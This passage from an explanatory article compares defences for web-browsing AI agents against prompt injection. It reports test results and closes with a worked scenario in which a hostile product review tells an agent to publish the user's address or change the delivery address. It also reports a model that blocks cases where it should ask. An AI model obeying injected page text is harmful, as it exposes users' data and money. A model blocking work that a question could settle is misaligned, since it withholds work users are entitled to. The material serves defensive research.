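2. An "action gate" considers each button, link and form field separately. A language model receives the task and the chain of elements that leads from the top of the page's structure down to that control. It decides whether the task calls for using the control. A hostile review elsewhere on the page can't affect this decision, because the model doesn't receive it.
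3. Another process works down through the page and labels each part by its author. It sets and locks the label for one level before revealing the next. A heading such as "Reviews" can therefore mark everything below it as users' text before the model has read a single review. No part can have a more trusted label than the part that contains it.
4. Ordinary code removes content the task doesn't need and makes any remaining outside content read-only. If the gate and the author label give a control different permissions, the stricter one applies.
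5. When the agent proposes an action, the code checks the control against the same permissions before the browser does anything.

An attacker can influence the labelling only if the hostile text lies on the chain leading to a control and nothing before it shows that outsiders wrote it. Villa and Tan looked for this arrangement in 5,664 captured pages. Of 90,408 pieces of outside content, 1,086 had a control beneath them, and 94 of those (about 0.1% of all the pieces) had no earlier sign of who wrote them. Most of the 94 controls were ordinary links, which the researchers consider low-risk because following a link on a well-built site doesn't change anything. Excluding those links leaves 15 controls.

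These counts are encouraging, but language models did the labelling, so their mistakes affect the result. An attacker can also choose a site with the rare arrangement, so the average across sites is a poor guide to the risk.

Prismata can separate a shop's description from its reviews, which no origin rule can do when both are on one page. But it doesn't separate one reviewer from another, because everything under the "Reviews" heading gets the same label. If the task requires reviews, a hostile review stays visible with the rest, and the protection comes from limiting what the agent can do after reading it.

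### What the Prismata tests measured

Villa and Tan tested Prismata with a GPT-5.4 mini agent on WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The attacks were pop-ups containing an offer of a shortcut, a claim that the task was complete, or a command for the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content, for example by clicking it.

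| Condition | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Offer of a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False claim of completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Order to ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

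When there was no attack, Prismata reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. That loss seems reasonable if attacks are common but high if they are rare. Model calls for a run of 20 tasks cost $1.62 with Prismata, up from $1.11 without it, even though it reused labels for repeated page structures.

The researchers also tested three kinds of attack adapted to Prismata on 20 tasks. Depending on the kind, the attacks succeeded in 65% to 100% of tasks without the defence and in none with it. With only 20 tasks, the true success rate for any one kind could still be about 14%.

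Pop-ups are relatively easy for this design to handle. Prismata can remove them altogether because a shopping task rarely needs advertisements. A hostile review is harder to handle when the user wants the agent to read reviews, and the main tests included no such attack. A smaller test used an attack meant to turn a site's own features against the user, for example by changing their email address. It succeeded once in 21 attempts without Prismata and never with it, but this difference is too small to show much.

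Prismata handles only text, so instructions in an image could get past it. It also relies on the agent acting only through a fixed set of browser actions, because an agent that can run its own code on the page could avoid the permissions entirely.

### Rating the risk of an action

An action check can ask a person before any action that would be hard to undo, whether an attacker prompted it or the agent made a mistake. It therefore doesn't have to find the hostile text. To decide when to ask, the software has to predict what a click will do.

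Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, created a dataset for training and testing such predictions. Trained annotators explored 193 websites and labelled 4,939 actions with one of three risk levels:

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | No lasting effect | Searching the site, typing a review without submitting it |
| LOW | A minor, reversible effect on the user alone | Adding an item to a cart, changing the language |
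| HIGH | A significant or irreversible effect, or one that may involve other people, money or the law | Posting a review, sending an email, deleting an account |

Models available in mid-2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, assigned the right risk level to fewer than 60% of the actions on average. Most recognised fewer than 60% of the HIGH-risk actions. GPT-4o mini recognised more of them, between 56% and 80% depending on the test, but made many other mistakes. Newer models may do better.

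The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read screenshots, on part of the dataset. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of HIGH-risk actions it recognised rose from 20% to 76%. On entertainment and social sites, two broad types of site it hadn't seen in training, it recognised only 67% of HIGH-risk actions.

A check that misses 24% of HIGH-risk actions isn't reliable enough to be used alone. If an agent attempts three such actions and the errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one gets through without a question. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 5% miss rate intolerable where money or legal commitments are involved.

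The models also raised false alarms, often because they based their ratings on a button's name. They rated a "Checkout" button as HIGH risk, although clicking it didn't place the order. They did the same with intermediate steps in a passport application, where only the final "Submit" button had a serious effect.

The risk levels rate the changes an action makes and don't cover data leaks. Using a site's search bar counts as SAFE, even though it sends the typed text, which could be a customer's name, to the site's server. An operator who wants to prevent exfiltration therefore needs a separate rule about what the agent may type and where. The tests also didn't include attackers, who could try to mislead the guardrail as well as the agent.

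### Comparing an action with the user's request

Risk alone doesn't show whether the user wants an action. Buying a kettle is HIGH risk but may be what the user requested, while changing the language is LOW risk and may have nothing to do with the task.

Chrome's User Alignment Critic addresses this difference. This separate Gemini model reviews each action the planning model proposes and rejects it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, such as its type and target, and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile review can't reach the critic directly. If the critic rejects an action, it sends the reason to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated failures.

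This isolation leaves the critic with less context. It could probably recognise that posting the user's address has nothing to do with buying a kettle, but it may not be able to detect that the agent chose a particular kettle because of a false review. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic makes either kind of mistake.

A check that can only approve or reject an action also has no good answer when the user's wishes are unclear. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) uses three decisions in a benchmark called SafeWebWorld. For each case, a model receives the user's goal, a written policy, a description of the page and a proposed action. It should answer EXECUTE if the policy permits the action, BLOCK if the policy prohibits it, and ASK if somebody must first clarify the user's authority or intent. For example, a policy might let the agent spend up to €40,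 require it to ask before spending more, and forbid it to publish personal data.

The benchmark has 3,000 test cases. WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, a model that predicts what web actions will do, chose EXECUTE in only 0.08% of the cases where it should have asked or blocked. But it never chose ASK in the 409 cases that called for it, apparently because it blocked nearly all of them. The model would get an almost perfect safety score if only unsafe actions counted, even though it would often stop work when one question could have settled whether to continue.

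The researchers also compared several well-known models on 300 of the cases. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Model | Executed when it should have asked or blocked (of 240) | Correctly asked (of 41) | Correctly blocked (of 199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 27 | 6 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 2 | 165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 6 | 190 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 36 | 148 |

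The much smaller Llama model did best at asking. Hu and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a ranking because the models ran with different settings, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't assume a more capable model will ask when it should.

Training improved average accuracy but not performance on matched cases. A combination of two specially trained models averaged 96% across the three decisions. The researchers then tested it on 30 sets of three matched cases, one for each decision. It got all three right in only about 9% of the sets, compared with 73% for the untrained Llama model. The researchers had also found that wording and templates in the benchmark could help predict the answers, so the 96% average may partly reflect those patterns. All the tests were offline, so they don't show how often agents fail on live sites.

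### One hostile review and three kinds of check

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the reviews of a kettle on `shop.example` and buy it if they are good. One of the 200 reviews contains instructions to publish the user's home address in a public reply. The table shows where each check could intervene.

| Check | What it examines | Could it stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, path and URL checks | The page's address | No, because the address is public and harmless |
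| Injection classifier | The page's text | Yes, if it recognises the instructions, though the agent may lose the whole page |
| Chrome's origin sets | The origin of each part | No, because the review comes from the shop's own origin |
| Prismata | The author of each part and the needs of the task | Yes, if it disables the reply button, though the review stays visible |
| Risk rating | The proposed reply | Yes, if it rates the reply as HIGH risk and the user refuses |
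| Chrome's action reviewer | The reply and the user's request | Yes, if it recognises that the reply doesn't help to buy a kettle |
| Three-way policy decision | The reply and the written policy | Yes, if the policy forbids publishing personal data and the model applies it |

Several checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If a classifier missed 20% of hostile reviews and an action check missed 24% of the resulting actions, the two together would miss about 5% of the attacks, provided their errors were independent. If both models read the review, an attacker might find wording that gets past both. Pairing the classifier with an action reviewer that never receives the page makes the system less vulnerable to this.

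The attack is harder to stop if it uses only what the task requires. Suppose the review instead leads the agent to change the delivery address to the attacker's. The agent needs the address form to buy the kettle, so Prismata might leave the form available, and the action reviewer might accept both the new address and the purchase. The risk rating would still cause the user to be asked before payment, but this protects the user only if the question shows the address along with the item and the price.
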